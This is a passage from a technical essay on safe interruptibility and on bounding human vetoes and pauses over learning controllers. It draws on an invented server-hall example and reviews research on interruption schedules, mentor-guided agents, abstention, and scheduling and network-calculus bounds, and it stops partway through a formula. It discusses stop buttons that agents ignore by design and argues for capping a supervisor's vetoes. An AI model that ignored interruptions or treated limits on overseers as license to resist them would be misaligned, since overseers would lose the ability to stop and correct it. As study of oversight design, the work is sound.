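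That gives about five trials in the first year and seven in the first million hours (114 years). A controller running since the Big Bang would have completed 16 or 17. Each tenfold increase in running time adds slightly more than one trial. Clearing a good setting takes 59 trials on average, and running that many would take about 10^51 hours.

The other schedules are much faster. The table gives expected numbers, using natural logarithms and constants of 1. In the last row, exploration stays at 10% and the cap at 90%, so the chance of a trial is 0.5% every hour.

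| Schedule | Trials in the first million hours | Ignored presses in the first million hours | Hours until 59 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 7 | 2,000 | 10^51 |
| Logarithmic | 3,100 | 79,000 | 6,300 |
| Fixed at 10% and 90% | 5,000 | 100,000 | 11,800 |

With fixed percentages, the supervisor could have an answer in about 16 months, but this schedule doesn't meet the definition of safe interruptibility because the cap never approaches 1. The logarithmic schedule meets the definition and gives an answer in less than nine months, but the button improves extremely slowly. After a million hours the controller still ignores 7% of presses, and reducing that to 1% would take more than 10^43 hours. The definition sets no deadline for either the trials or a reliable button, so a schedule can meet it while delaying one of them almost indefinitely.

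The definition concerns only the limit, so the designer is also free to choose the early schedule. The controller could keep exploration at 10% and the cap at 90% until 59 trials have run, then switch to the square-root schedule. It would still be safely interruptible, and the 59 trials would take 16 months on average. A designer who wants results by a certain date has to add that as a separate requirement, but can keep the long-run guarantee.

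### A button that sometimes does nothing

Orseau and Armstrong stress that the cap is the chance that the agent obeys a button press, not the chance that a person presses the button. The cap is part of the agent. Under the square-root schedule with both constants at 1, a press at the first visit to a state never works. A press works half the time at the fourth visit, 90% of the time at the hundredth, and 99% at the ten-thousandth. The button is therefore least reliable when the agent has learned least, when people are most likely to need it.

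Current guidance asks for the opposite. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point". It advises developers to build the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. A deliberately unreliable button also makes faults harder to spot, because when a press has no effect, the operator can't tell whether the agent ignored it at random, as designed, the wiring failed, or someone has interfered with the system.

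The defence of the cap is that people can press again. Because the agent makes a fresh draw at every step, three presses in a row of a button that works 90% of the time will all fail only one time in a thousand. A short delay may not matter if harm builds up over many steps, as when a hall slowly overheats, but a second press comes too late if a single step can do the damage, as with a payment to the wrong account.

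The cap is also unnecessary once learning has finished. Orseau and Armstrong point out that a designer could train an agent without interruptions and add the button afterwards. The difficulty arises only when the agent must keep learning while people can interrupt it.

A better option in the server hall is to keep the emergency stop fully reliable and limit only the vetoes based on uncertainty. If a random tenth of the hourly proposals go ahead, the 59 trials take about 590 hours, as calculated earlier. That is 20 times faster than the fixed schedule, under which the controller picks the warmer setting in only one hour in 20. If the supervisor uses the emergency stop only after an alarm, the trial has already produced the result that matters, and no evidence is lost as long as the log keeps that result.

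### Experiments that need an unbroken run

A new random draw at every step protects the supervisor, but it can make long experiments nearly impossible. Suppose the hall's controller acts every five minutes, as in Luo and colleagues' cooling plants, and the supervisor can interrupt each action. A one-hour trial then needs 12 uninterrupted actions in a row. If the supervisor presses the button at every action and it works 90% of the time, the trial has a one in a trillion chance of finishing. A designer who wants complete trials should make one draw per trial instead of one per action.

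Orseau and Armstrong faced the same difficulty in their most general theorem. The theorem concerns an ideal agent, devised by Lattimore and Hutter, that can learn any deterministic computable environment, meaning any world that a computer program could generate without chance. The agent has a list of all such worlds and acts as if it were in the first one that fits everything it has observed. Sometimes it explores at random for several steps in a row. Single random actions would not be enough, because two worlds may differ only in what follows a particular sequence of actions, such as entering the combination to a safe.

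The original agent began exploring at step t with probability 1/t, for log t steps. With so little exploration, the cap could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), which Orseau and Armstrong call "unsatisfyingly slow". They raised the probability to about 1/(2√t), which let the cap rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), and proved that the agent is still safely interruptible in the weak sense. The proof multiplies the chance of starting to explore, the chance that no interruption occurs for the required number of steps, and the chance of picking the right sequence at random. Summed over all steps, this product is infinite, so the agent runs every experiment it needs infinitely often.

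The guarantee that the agent will "eventually" learn is even weaker here than in the server hall. With two possible actions, a ten-step experiment and the button pressed constantly, the chance that a successful run starts at step one million is about 2 × 10^−18. No computer could run the agent, and the theorem doesn't cover alarms that occur by chance.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a rate at which its agent learns, not just a guarantee that it eventually will. The agent, which is also too demanding for any computer to run, hands control to a trusted mentor at random times. The chance of a handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and each handover lasts for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of t. If the agent discounts rewards by 10% per step, then at step one million it has a 1% chance of starting a handover, which would last about 23 steps.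 The number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. Ignoring constants, which can be large, that is about 10,000 of the first million steps.

This reverses the usual effect of human control on learning. In the earlier calculations, the substitute policy never tried the warmer setting, so every interruption prevented a trial. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, the mentor does the exploring, and the agent gets its evidence by handing over control. For the server hall, this would work only if at least one mentor were willing to try the warmer setting. The agent also avoids unfamiliar situations in general, so it may miss some harmless opportunities that its mentors never take.

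### Several agents at once

When several agents learn together, each can also be misled by interruptions of the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam can still take over, but he is afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

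The original definition doesn't carry over to this setting, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that every combination of actions in every state keeps occurring, and that what an agent learns from a given experience doesn't depend on the cap. Q-learning meets these requirements if every agent can see all the others' actions, but it can fail to meet them if each agent sees only its own.

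In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. As the cap rises, the first agent finds that playing 0 almost never earns the reward, although it would whenever the second agent also played 0. An agent that could see both actions would learn this, but one that sees only its own will attribute the lack of reward to playing 0.

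The paper's remedy is to tell every agent when an interruption has occurred anywhere in the system, and to delete those steps from the data. Deleting data this way is generally risky because removing every step that leads to a certain state, for example, would make that state look unreachable. Deletion works in the paper's model because interruptions depend on the situation and not on how the action turns out. That condition fails if a supervisor ends a trial when an alarm sounds. If the controller then deletes the interrupted trials, it will estimate that the warmer setting never causes alarms.

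Joint experiments can also take far longer. Suppose two controllers share a cooling plant, and a useful trial requires both to choose the warmer setting in the same hour. Each controller has its own supervisor, who presses the button every hour. With exploration at 10% and the cap at 90%, each controller chooses the warmer setting with probability 0.5%, so both choose it in one hour out of 40,000. Getting 59 joint trials would take about 270 years, compared with 16 months for a single controller. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that their schedules are slow because they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that real systems could use faster ones.

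Stopping an agent that has delegated work may leave its subtasks running elsewhere. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking all such subtasks and having a safe procedure for resuming work if an interruption proves unwarranted.

### Faster schedules and interruptions with notice

Orseau and Armstrong asked whether the cap could rise faster without losing the guarantee. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) found that it can rise as 1 − c′/n, where c′ is less than 1, if the agent never stops exploring, meaning that every action always keeps some chance of being chosen. They wanted permanent exploration as a defense against attackers, who could feed false information to a predictable agent and trap it where nobody can interrupt it.

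The button becomes reliable sooner, but the trials take longer to accumulate. With exploration fixed at 10% and c′ close to 1, the hall's controller would ignore only about 14 presses in a million hours and would have about an even chance of running any trials in that time. Reaching 59 trials would take about 10^512 hours.

No schedule avoids this trade-off if the supervisor always presses the button and the substitute policy never tries the warmer setting. The controller can then try that setting only when it ignores a press, so 59 trials require at least 59 ignored presses. If the cap rose as 1 − 1/n², the controller would ignore fewer than two presses in total, on average, and the trials would eventually stop permanently.

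The other open question concerned scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. Ideally, an agent that knows an interruption is coming should prepare for it, for example by finishing a delicate task first. Orseau and Armstrong suspected that this would need a completely different solution. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone avoiding other aircraft and scheduled some interruptions in advance, but did not warn the drone. They added a rule for when control returns to the drone, and set the cap to 1 because the drone's training was over.

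Their drone navigates partly from memory, which keeps changing while someone else is steering, so the drone can be less able to fly safely when it regains control than it was before the interruption. Of the flights interrupted once for 20 steps, 48% failed but would have succeeded without the interruption. Splitting the 20 steps into four interruptions lowered that figure to 30%. Three interruptions of ten steps each also did less harm than the single long one, at about 35%, even though they lasted longer in total. Erasing the drone's memory when it regained control made collisions more common.

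The drone performed better when it received a signal after each step showing whether someone had overridden its last action, and was trained with that signal. The best version had 74% fewer collisions after regaining control than the standard version. In a small test with a human operator, failures caused by the interruption fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%.

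## When no safe experiment is informative enough

A better schedule of vetoes helps only if some trial is safe enough to allow. The server hall has such a trial, because staff can end a bad hour by restoring the old setting. In other systems, every action that would show whether the good or bad case holds also uses up some of the safety margin needed in the bad case. The supervisor then has a sound reason to refuse each informative trial, and no quota, cooldown or cap on vetoes removes that reason.

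### Evidence has to come before commitment

Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, works out how much performance a controller loses when no safe experiment is informative enough. The controller has to stay safe under every explanation that was plausible at the start, and it is compared with an oracle, an imaginary controller that knows the true explanation and has to stay safe only under that one.

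A controller *commits* when it takes the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if a rival explanation were true. Only evidence collected earlier can justify that action, because the action's own result arrives afterward. *Precommitment information* is the most evidence, in nats, that any safe controller could collect on average before it commits.

A log of the whole run can therefore be misleading. It may contain more than enough evidence to settle the question, with most of it coming from actions the controller should not have taken until the question was settled.

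Suppose a system is either sound or faulty, and commitment pays off only if it is sound. The less evidence there is before commitment, the more alike the two cases look to the controller. If it almost never commits on a faulty system, it will then rarely commit on a sound one either, and it forgoes the extra reward. In symbols, let G be the reward on a sound system that only commitment can earn, I the precommitment information, and α the highest permitted chance of committing on a faulty system. On a sound system, the controller's expected loss compared with the oracle is at least

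G × (½e^(−I) − α),

apart from a small correction for the rare runs that break the safety limit. Each extra nat divides the first term by about 2.7. If I has a ceiling that stays the same however long the system runs, and α is small, the controller always loses a fixed share of G.

### A device that may be worn

Saligrama's simplest example is a device with limited thermal headroom, a margin against overheating that never recovers once lost. In each round, the controller picks a power level u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. The device loses θu² of headroom, where θ measures wear and is zero for a healthy device. The headroom must not fall below zero, but the controller can't observe it directly. It receives only a reading equal to θu plus random noise with standard deviation σ.

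With a headroom of 1, a wear of 1 and noise of 0.5, one round at full power would use all of a worn device's headroom and give θ²u²/(2σ²) = 2 nats of evidence. A second round would give 2 more nats but would overheat a worn device. Lower power doesn't help. At a tenth of full power, each round uses a hundredth of the headroom and gives 0.02 nats, so the hundred rounds that use up the headroom also give 2 nats in total.

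The amount of evidence the controller needs depends on the permitted risk. Saligrama sets this risk at 1/T² for a run of T rounds, which is one in a million for 1,000 rounds. The lower bound on the loss then disappears only when the evidence reaches 2 ln T − ln 2, or about 13 nats for 1,000 rounds. Seven rounds at full power would supply that much, but only the first is safe.

A cautious controller that spreads the headroom evenly over the 1,000 rounds can run at a power level of about 0.03 and earn a total reward of 32. The oracle earns 1,000 on a healthy device, so G is 968. The formula gives a lower bound of 66 on the expected loss, but the true loss is higher. If the controller is allowed to mistake a worn device for a healthy one only once in a million times, even the best statistical test using the 2 nats of information would clear a healthy device only 0.3% of the time, so the controller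 loses nearly all of the 968.

Over a million rounds, the supply stays at 2 nats, but the requirement rises to about 27 because Saligrama lowers the permitted risk as the run gets longer. With the risk fixed at one in a million, the requirement would stay at 13, still more than the 2 available. A designer who accepted more risk, and was willing to ruin 5% of worn devices, could clear 64% of healthy ones with the same 2 nats.

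A veto budget would be dangerous here. Once the supervisor's vetoes ran out, it would force the device to run at full power without having added any evidence about whether the device was worn. A worn device would overheat in the second round.

### What has to change

When precommitment information has a ceiling, better data analysis can't remove it. The experiment has to change, but small changes to the device can be enough. If the device regained 1% of its original headroom every round, a controller that used the new headroom as it arrived could collect about 22 nats over 1,000 rounds. The information available would keep growing in proportion to the length of the run, much faster than the amount required.

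A different sensor would also work. The original one responds only while the device is running, so it provides no evidence once the power is zero. With a sensor that measured the remaining headroom with the same noise, the controller could use up half the headroom a worn device would have, switch the device off and keep taking readings. A worn device would have 0.5 left and a healthy one would have 1, and each reading would add half a nat of evidence. Fewer than 30 readings would supply the missing evidence without further wear.

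Limited evidence can also narrow the choice without settling it. In one of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components is drifting towards a safety limit, and the controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds. It must then divide its protection among all the components it hasn't ruled out, which slows the system down. It rules out a component only when the chance of wrongly clearing the faulty one is at most one in a million. On average, 3.6 components remained, and in about 11% of runs only one did. The average reward per round was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a controller that protected all eight components and 1 for a controller that was given the identity of the faulty one.

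Saligrama also proves that a controller can catch up with the oracle if it has a safe experiment that it can repeat, that stays informative, and that returns the system to a state from which the next experiment is safe. The loss must also shrink as the controller's estimate improves.

The example is a vehicle that drives towards a wall and brakes as hard as it can. It earns more by starting faster, but nobody knows how strong the brakes are. The controller starts at a speed that would be safe with the weakest plausible brakes. Each stop provides a new measurement of braking strength, and the vehicle returns to its starting point. The controller raises the speed only as far as would be safe if braking strength were at the lower end of its confidence range. Over T attempts, its total loss grows no faster than √(T log T), so the loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. A controller that never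 raised the speed would lose the same amount on every attempt. In 20,000 simulated runs of 5,000 attempts each, the vehicle never hit the wall under the learning controller.

Estimating cautiously matters as much as having more data. A controller that used its average measurement would overestimate the brakes' strength half the time, and every overestimate causes a collision. More data makes the overestimate smaller but no less likely. By the eleventh attempt, such a controller would have hit the wall in 82% of runs.

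The braking result works because the safe manoeuvre is also the informative one. The result covers a single unknown number and requires the controller to know in advance which direction is cautious. In other systems, a controller can have plenty of precommitment information and still fail. Ruling out different dangers may require different experiments, with no single safe plan that includes them all, or the controller may learn that a better regime exists but have no safe way to reach it.

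### Exploring until something breaks

The proofs about interruption schedules required an agent to try every action infinitely often and assumed that it could always get back to where it had been. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove results without the second assumption. They study *asymptotically optimal* agents, whose performance eventually approaches the best possible from their current situation in any environment a computer could simulate, including ones with chance events. This is a weak requirement because even an agent in an inescapable trap meets it, since nothing it could do there would be better.

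Cohen and colleagues prove that in sufficiently difficult environments, an agent that meets even this weak requirement of asymptotic optimality ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent is incapacitated when it has no recognisable opportunity left to act in a way that would have even a small fixed chance of destroying it. In the real world, that would be a severe loss of ability, since almost anyone who can hold a pen or cross a road has such opportunities.

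The proof first shows that an agent that has to do well in every possible environment can never stop trying any sequence of actions. Suppose it stopped trying one after a thousand attempts. In some possible environment, everything up to then looks the same, but attempt 1,001 leads to the highest possible reward forever. The agent would miss that reward by stopping, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If a sequence has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero with more attempts.

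"Sufficiently difficult" means that the agent never finds a way to get nearly the highest possible reward forever. An agent that found one could stop exploring, although the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review keep exploring even then. The result is slightly weaker for agents that only have to do well on average over time, because destruction either happens or stops being regularly within reach.

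One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have jumped.

It can therefore be a mistake to require a guarantee that a system will eventually learn the best policy. In distributed computing terms, "the agent eventually learns to act optimally" is a liveness property and "the agent is never destroyed" is a safety property. In these environments, an agent can satisfy both only by becoming incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian agent may at some point stop exploring because the risk isn't worth it, and they call this reasonable.

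The danger in the theorem comes from a guarantee that covers every action without limit. The trials in the server hall are a fixed number of tests of one setting, and the hall recovers from each of them, so the theorem isn't an argument against them. A designer can judge the risk of each trial on a particular list before guaranteeing that they will all take place.

### Asking a mentor

If trials are too dangerous, the obvious alternative source of evidence is a person who already knows what is safe. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes hands control to a mentor and never explores by itself. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions and their results. They prove that its chance of handing over control falls to zero and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

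Mentee can also do better than its mentor. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with rewards and permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues don't prove a limit on the total number of handovers or guarantee that Mentee is safe overall. It may generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

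Plaut and his co-authors prove limits on how many questions their agents ask. The agents follow a learned rule in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. A situation is familiar if it is close enough to an earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is now considering.

Even if an agent can carry advice over to similar situations, the mentor's rule also has to be simple enough to learn. In their 2024 impossibility proof, Plaut and colleagues show why by dividing the possible situations into many small sections, where an answer in one gives no information about the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but together these risks make catastrophe nearly certain.

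The limits depend on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. The 2024 paper bounds the added chance of catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues also bounds how much less reward the agent earns than its mentor, even when some mistakes are permanent. The table gives the approximate maximum number of questions in a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Measurements per situation (n) | 2024 limit, T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 2025 limit, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
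|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |
| 50 | 930,000 | 870,000 |

With 50 measurements, the number Luo and colleagues used for their cooling plants, both limits allow the agent to ask on most steps. The share of steps on which it asks eventually falls to zero, but extremely slowly. Plaut and colleagues describe their 2025 bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that a set of earlier records could improve them greatly. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One reason is that it has to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

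As in the server hall, the mentor can only pass on what they already know. An engineer who had read the thermal device's maintenance history might answer the question, but one who hadn't would recommend the cautious plan, which earns 32 out of 1,000.

### Delegating the risky step

In Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), as Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. The agent then works out which of these permitted actions is best.

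Plaut and colleagues note that Kosoy's guarantee that the agent can outperform a safe mentor applies only when the numbers of states and possible explanations are finite. They also note that the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the number of states. A system described by 50 continuous readings will practically never be in the same state twice, so it would need a way to group similar states.

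Much of this method's safety depends on the assumption that the mentor takes only safe actions. If a supervisor acting as mentor runs the server hall at the warmer setting for an hour, the controller can infer from that choice that the setting is safe, whether or not an alarm sounds. The inference fails if the supervisor was guessing. A designer who wants to rely on delegation should ask what the mentor knew before taking the step. If the mentor knew nothing, the step was an experiment carried out by a human, and its result is one of the many observations needed to answer the question.

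### Abstaining

A system without a mentor can decline to act when a case looks too unfamiliar. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that either carries out an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero and, like a veto, gives no information about what the policy would have done. Carrying out the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the cases where the policy is known to work and divides it into small cells. Outside the region, it always abstains. Inside, it carries out the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy does harm there, then abstains in that cell permanently. The supervisor in the server hall does the opposite, refusing the warmer setting until the results show that it is safe. Liaw and Plaut can let the policy act by default inside the region because they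 assume that rewards change only gradually between similar cases, which limits how bad a mistake there can be.

With T rounds and n measurements per case, the expected loss is at most about T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), plus the number of cases expected to fall outside the region. The region grows slowly with T, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero if the cases come from a fixed distribution. Even with one measurement per case, and ignoring constants, the first term is larger than the number of rounds until T is more than 20 million, so the guarantee is uninformative before then. The algorithm may do much better than its bound.

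Liaw and Plaut also prove that both halves of the design are necessary. An agent that always acts in the first round, however strange the case, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every case is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that the loss per round shrinks to zero. Abstaining protects a system while it learns from other cases, so a system with no other cases to learn from learns no more than it would under a permanent veto.

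### Smaller, reversible and simulated trials

Whether smaller trials help depends on how quickly the danger and the evidence each shrink as the trials get smaller. In the thermal device, both shrink with the square of the power level, so many small trials that cause the same total wear as one large trial also give the same total evidence. If the wear shrank with the fourth power and the evidence still with the square, a thousand small trials would give about 32 times as much evidence as one large trial for the same total wear. If the wear shrank only in proportion to the power level, they would give a thousandth as much evidence for the same total wear. An engineer can often estimate these relationships before running any trial, and should do so before assuming that a gentler test is better.

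Reversible trials avoid permanent harm by definition, but someone has to know they are reversible. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow an action only if the system can probably return to its current state afterwards, or will probably reach states similar to ones already seen. The remaining risk adds up over many trials. A system can also return to the same visible state while something hidden wears out. The thermal device looks the same after every round because the controller can't see the headroom. In the server hall, restoring the old setting ends the overheating but wouldn't undo any heat damage to the disks.

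Simulated trials are safe and cheap, which is why people who build driving agents use them. But a simulator of the thermal device would need the wear as an input, and nobody knows the wear. Someone could run it once with a wear of 0 and once with a wear of 1 to find which test best separates the two cases. Those runs would give the same results whatever the real device's condition, so they would not change the odds of either case. Simulation provides evidence only when it brings in facts the controller lacked, such as laboratory measurements of the same component.

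A physical copy of the device is often better. If devices from one batch wear alike, an engineer can run a spare at full power until there are enough readings to answer the question, and lose at most one device. Plaut and colleagues accept that developers could train agents entirely in settings where every error is recoverable, but argue that sufficiently general agents will still meet new situations once in use. Testing a spare has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it only shows how devices from that batch wear under the test conditions. The engineer still has to judge whether the device in service is similar enough.

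## How long a limited veto can delay learning

Unlike the worn device, the server hall has a trial that is both informative and safe enough to allow, but the supervisor has the power to stop it. If a rule limits that power, fairly simple arithmetic gives the longest time the trials can take. The interruption schedules, by contrast, guaranteed only that trials would happen eventually, which in one case meant after 10^51 hours.

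The calculation assumes that the supervisor uses every pause or veto the rule allows, at the moments when they delay the trials most. Even a conscientious supervisor who follows the 5% limit would do much the same.

The methods come from engineering work on data networks, computer scheduling and radio interference, and none of that work is about people supervising AI. All the results are adapted here to pauses and vetoes, and the numbers for the server hall are invented.

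### Pauses

Suppose each pause lasts D hours. The supervisor can hold at most b pauses, may use them one after another, and regains one every P hours. The controller needs N hours of trials. We count time from when the controller is ready for its first trial and the supervisor has all b pauses.

In the first T hours, the supervisor can start at most b + T/P pauses, which stop the hall for at most D × (b + T/P) hours. The controller can use the remaining time, so

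running time ≥ T − bD − T × D/P.

The trials are finished once the running time reaches N. Solving for T gives

T ≤ (N + bD)/(1 − D/P).

The numerator is the work to be done plus the whole stock of pauses. The denominator is the share of time the hall runs once the supervisor has used up the stock and can use only new pauses as they arrive.

A good setting needs 59 trials on average, which would take 59 hours without pauses. If each pause lasts ten hours, and the human starts with three pauses and gains another every 24 hours, the initial three can add 30 hours and the new ones can take up 10 of every 24 hours, leaving 14 for trials. The trials therefore finish within (59 + 30) ÷ (14/24), or about 153 hours.

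The bound rises steeply as the length of a pause approaches the time it takes to regain one. It is 452 hours with 18-hour pauses and 3,072 hours, or about four months, with 23-hour pauses. With 24-hour pauses there is no bound, because each pause ends just as the next becomes available, so the hall could stay paused indefinitely.

A larger stock of pauses does much less harm. Each extra ten-hour pause adds about 17 hours to the bound, so a stock of ten gives a bound of 273 hours.

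### The same bound for data packets

Network engineers had a similar problem with data that has to wait for other data. Cruz (1991), in *A calculus for network delay. I. Network elements in isolation*, developed a way to calculate the longest delay without using probabilities. It relies on "burstiness constraints", which the thesis *A Calculus for Network Delay and a Note on Topologies* defines as limits on the amount of data in any interval, based on the interval's length. A common limit is a burst B plus a long-run rate r multiplied by the length, which is the token bucket again.

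The field is now called network calculus, and *Network Calculus* (Le Boudec and Thiran, 2001) collects its main results. One of them concerns a link that carries C units of data per second and gives one stream priority over another. If the priority stream sends at most B + rt units in any t seconds, and r is less than C, the other stream gets at least as much service as if it had waited B/(C − r) seconds and then received a steady rate of C − r. Le Boudec and Thiran impose this limit so that the priority stream does not starve the other.

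This applies to pauses if paused hours are the stream with priority and trial hours are the stream that waits. The link supplies one hour of time per hour, so C is 1. The pauses have a burst of bD = 30 hours and a long-run rate of D/P = 10/24. The trials then wait at most 51 hours, and 59 hours of work at a rate of 14/24 takes another 101, so the total is again about 153 hours. The requirement r < C becomes D < P.

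### An exact answer from scheduling

The figure of 153 hours is slightly too high because the formula counts fractions of a pause. Real-time scheduling, the study of computers that must finish tasks by a deadline, gives the exact answer. In *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993) calculate R, the longest time a task can take when more urgent tasks keep interrupting it. R is the sum of the task's own computing time, any time it is blocked by less urgent tasks, and the time taken by every interruption that can occur within R. They credit Joseph and Pandya's *Finding Response Times in a Real-Time System* (1986) with the first analysis of this kind.

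R appears on both sides because a task that takes longer is interrupted more times. In one of their examples, a task needs 5 units of computing time. Two more urgent tasks, which need 1 and 2 units, each interrupt it once, so it finishes after 8. If the first interruption took 2 units longer, the task would finish 4 units later, after 12, because the second urgent task returns every 9 units and would interrupt it again.

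For the pauses, the equation is

R = 59 + 20 + 10 × (R/24, rounded up).

The 20 hours come from the two extra pauses in the full stock. Audsley and colleagues solve such equations by putting in a value for R, calculating the right-hand side, and using the result as the next value of R until it stops changing. Starting from zero, this gives 79, 119, 129, 139 and 139 again, so the worst case is 139 hours, during which the supervisor pauses the system eight times.

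The simple formula is still useful because it makes the effect of each part of the rule easy to see. In *Efficient computation of response time bounds under fixed-priority scheduling*, Bini and Baruah obtain a bound of the same form by replacing each rounded-up number with the original number plus one, and they also prove a tighter bound. For a stock of one ten-hour pause, the simple formula gives 118 hours, the tighter bound gives 111, and the exact answer is 109.

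### Single vetoes

A ten-hour pause costs the controller ten one-hour trials, while a veto costs it only one. Suppose the controller makes r proposals an hour, and the supervisor has a stock of b vetoes and gains v new ones an hour. In T hours the controller makes rT proposals and the supervisor refuses at most b + vT of them. At least N trials have therefore gone ahead by the time

T = (N + b)/(r − v).

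Suppose there is one proposal an hour, and the veto budget is a stock of three plus one more every 24 hours. The bound for 59 trials is then 62/(23/24), or about 65 hours, which is only six hours longer than with no vetoes. The larger budget described earlier, a stock of ten plus one more every twelve hours, gives about 75 hours.

These figures assume that every proposal is an informative trial. If the controller can propose a useful trial only every 30 hours, perhaps because the conditions have to be right, a supervisor who regains a veto every 24 hours can block all of them. The table shows how quickly the guarantee disappears with the same budget of three vetoes plus one more every 24 hours.

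| Time between informative proposals | 59 trials without vetoes | Longest time with vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59 hours | 65 hours |
| 12 hours | 30 days | 62 days |
| 20 hours | 49 days | 310 days |
| 23 hours | 57 days | 3.9 years |
| 24 hours or more | 59 days or more | No limit |

A limit on vetoes can therefore look strict and still fail to protect learning. A controller that acts every five minutes, like the one in the cooling plants, makes 360 decisions in 30 hours. If only one of them is an informative trial, the supervisor can prevent the controller from learning anything about the setting by vetoing that one decision, which is less than 0.3% of the total. Anyone checking the overall veto rate would conclude that the supervisor hardly ever intervened.

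The limit has to depend on how often informative trials come up. For example, the supervisor could regain a veto only after every second informative proposal, however long that takes. With a proposal every 30 hours and a stock of three vetoes, the 59 trials would finish within 3,720 hours, or about five months, compared with two and a half months without vetoes.

Someone has to decide in advance which proposals count as informative, and that depends on the question being studied. If the question is about heatwaves and the hall has ten very hot hours a year, each on a different day, one veto a day is enough to keep all ten hours out of the data.

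A veto of a one-hour trial should cover the whole hour. If the controller could repeat a vetoed proposal a minute later, three vetoes would protect the hall for only three minutes. A larger r shortens the delay, so r should count the hours available for trials instead of the number of requests. Otherwise the controller could shorten the delay by proposing more often.

### A jammer that listens first

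A supervisor who sees each proposal before deciding can save vetoes for the trials that matter. *AntiJam* (Richa, Scheideler and colleagues, 2010), a paper on wireless networking, studies a jammer with the same advantage. It extends earlier work by Awerbuch and colleagues on devices that share a radio channel while a jammer tries to disrupt them. The jammer in *AntiJam* knows the devices' whole history and can sense whether the channel is in use before deciding to jam it, so it need not waste energy jamming an idle channel.

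In any window of at least T time steps, the jammer must leave at least a share ε of the steps free. Richa and colleagues contrast this with earlier defences that assume the jammer has a finite total budget, and doubt that those would work against heavy jamming that never stops. A veto budget that refills also never runs out for good, so the system can't rely on waiting for the supervisor to use it up.

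Over a long enough run, the devices provably send messages successfully in a constant fraction of the free steps, with high probability. The guaranteed fraction doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, but it can be tiny. It is roughly e^(−c/ε²) for some constant c, so it falls extremely fast as free steps become rarer.

The limit on the jammer carries over to pauses, but the protocol solves a problem the controller doesn't have. The devices have no central coordinator and can't distinguish jamming from two devices transmitting at once, whereas the controller can tell when it is paused and can use every hour when it isn't.

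The earlier pause rule fits this model. In any 360 hours, a supervisor with a stock of three ten-hour pauses and one more every 24 hours can stop the hall for at most 30 + 150 = 180 hours, and in longer windows for less than half the time. A designer could also replace the separate pauses with a cap that lets the supervisor stop the hall for at most half of any 360-hour window. The supervisor could then use all 180 hours at once, after which the hall would have to run for the next 180. The 59 hours of trials would finish within 239 hours. That is 100 hours more than the exact worst case under the original rule, but the cap is simpler to check and lets the supervisor choose how long each pause lasts.

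### Trials that need unbroken time

The pause formula counts running hours, which assumes that an interrupted trial can continue where it left off. Response-time analysis makes the same assumption about computer tasks. But many experiments have to start again after an interruption. For example, if a trial measures how heat builds up in the racks over most of a day, an interruption lets the racks cool.

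Suppose such a trial takes 20 hours. Under the same pause rule, once the supervisor has used up the initial stock, the hall runs for 14 hours between pauses. That adds up to about 5,100 hours a year, more than half the time. The controller can start a trial every day, but it never finishes one.

Each pause can now waste the pause itself and nearly all of an unfinished trial. If a trial takes L hours, the cost of a pause is therefore at most D + L hours instead of D, and the formula becomes

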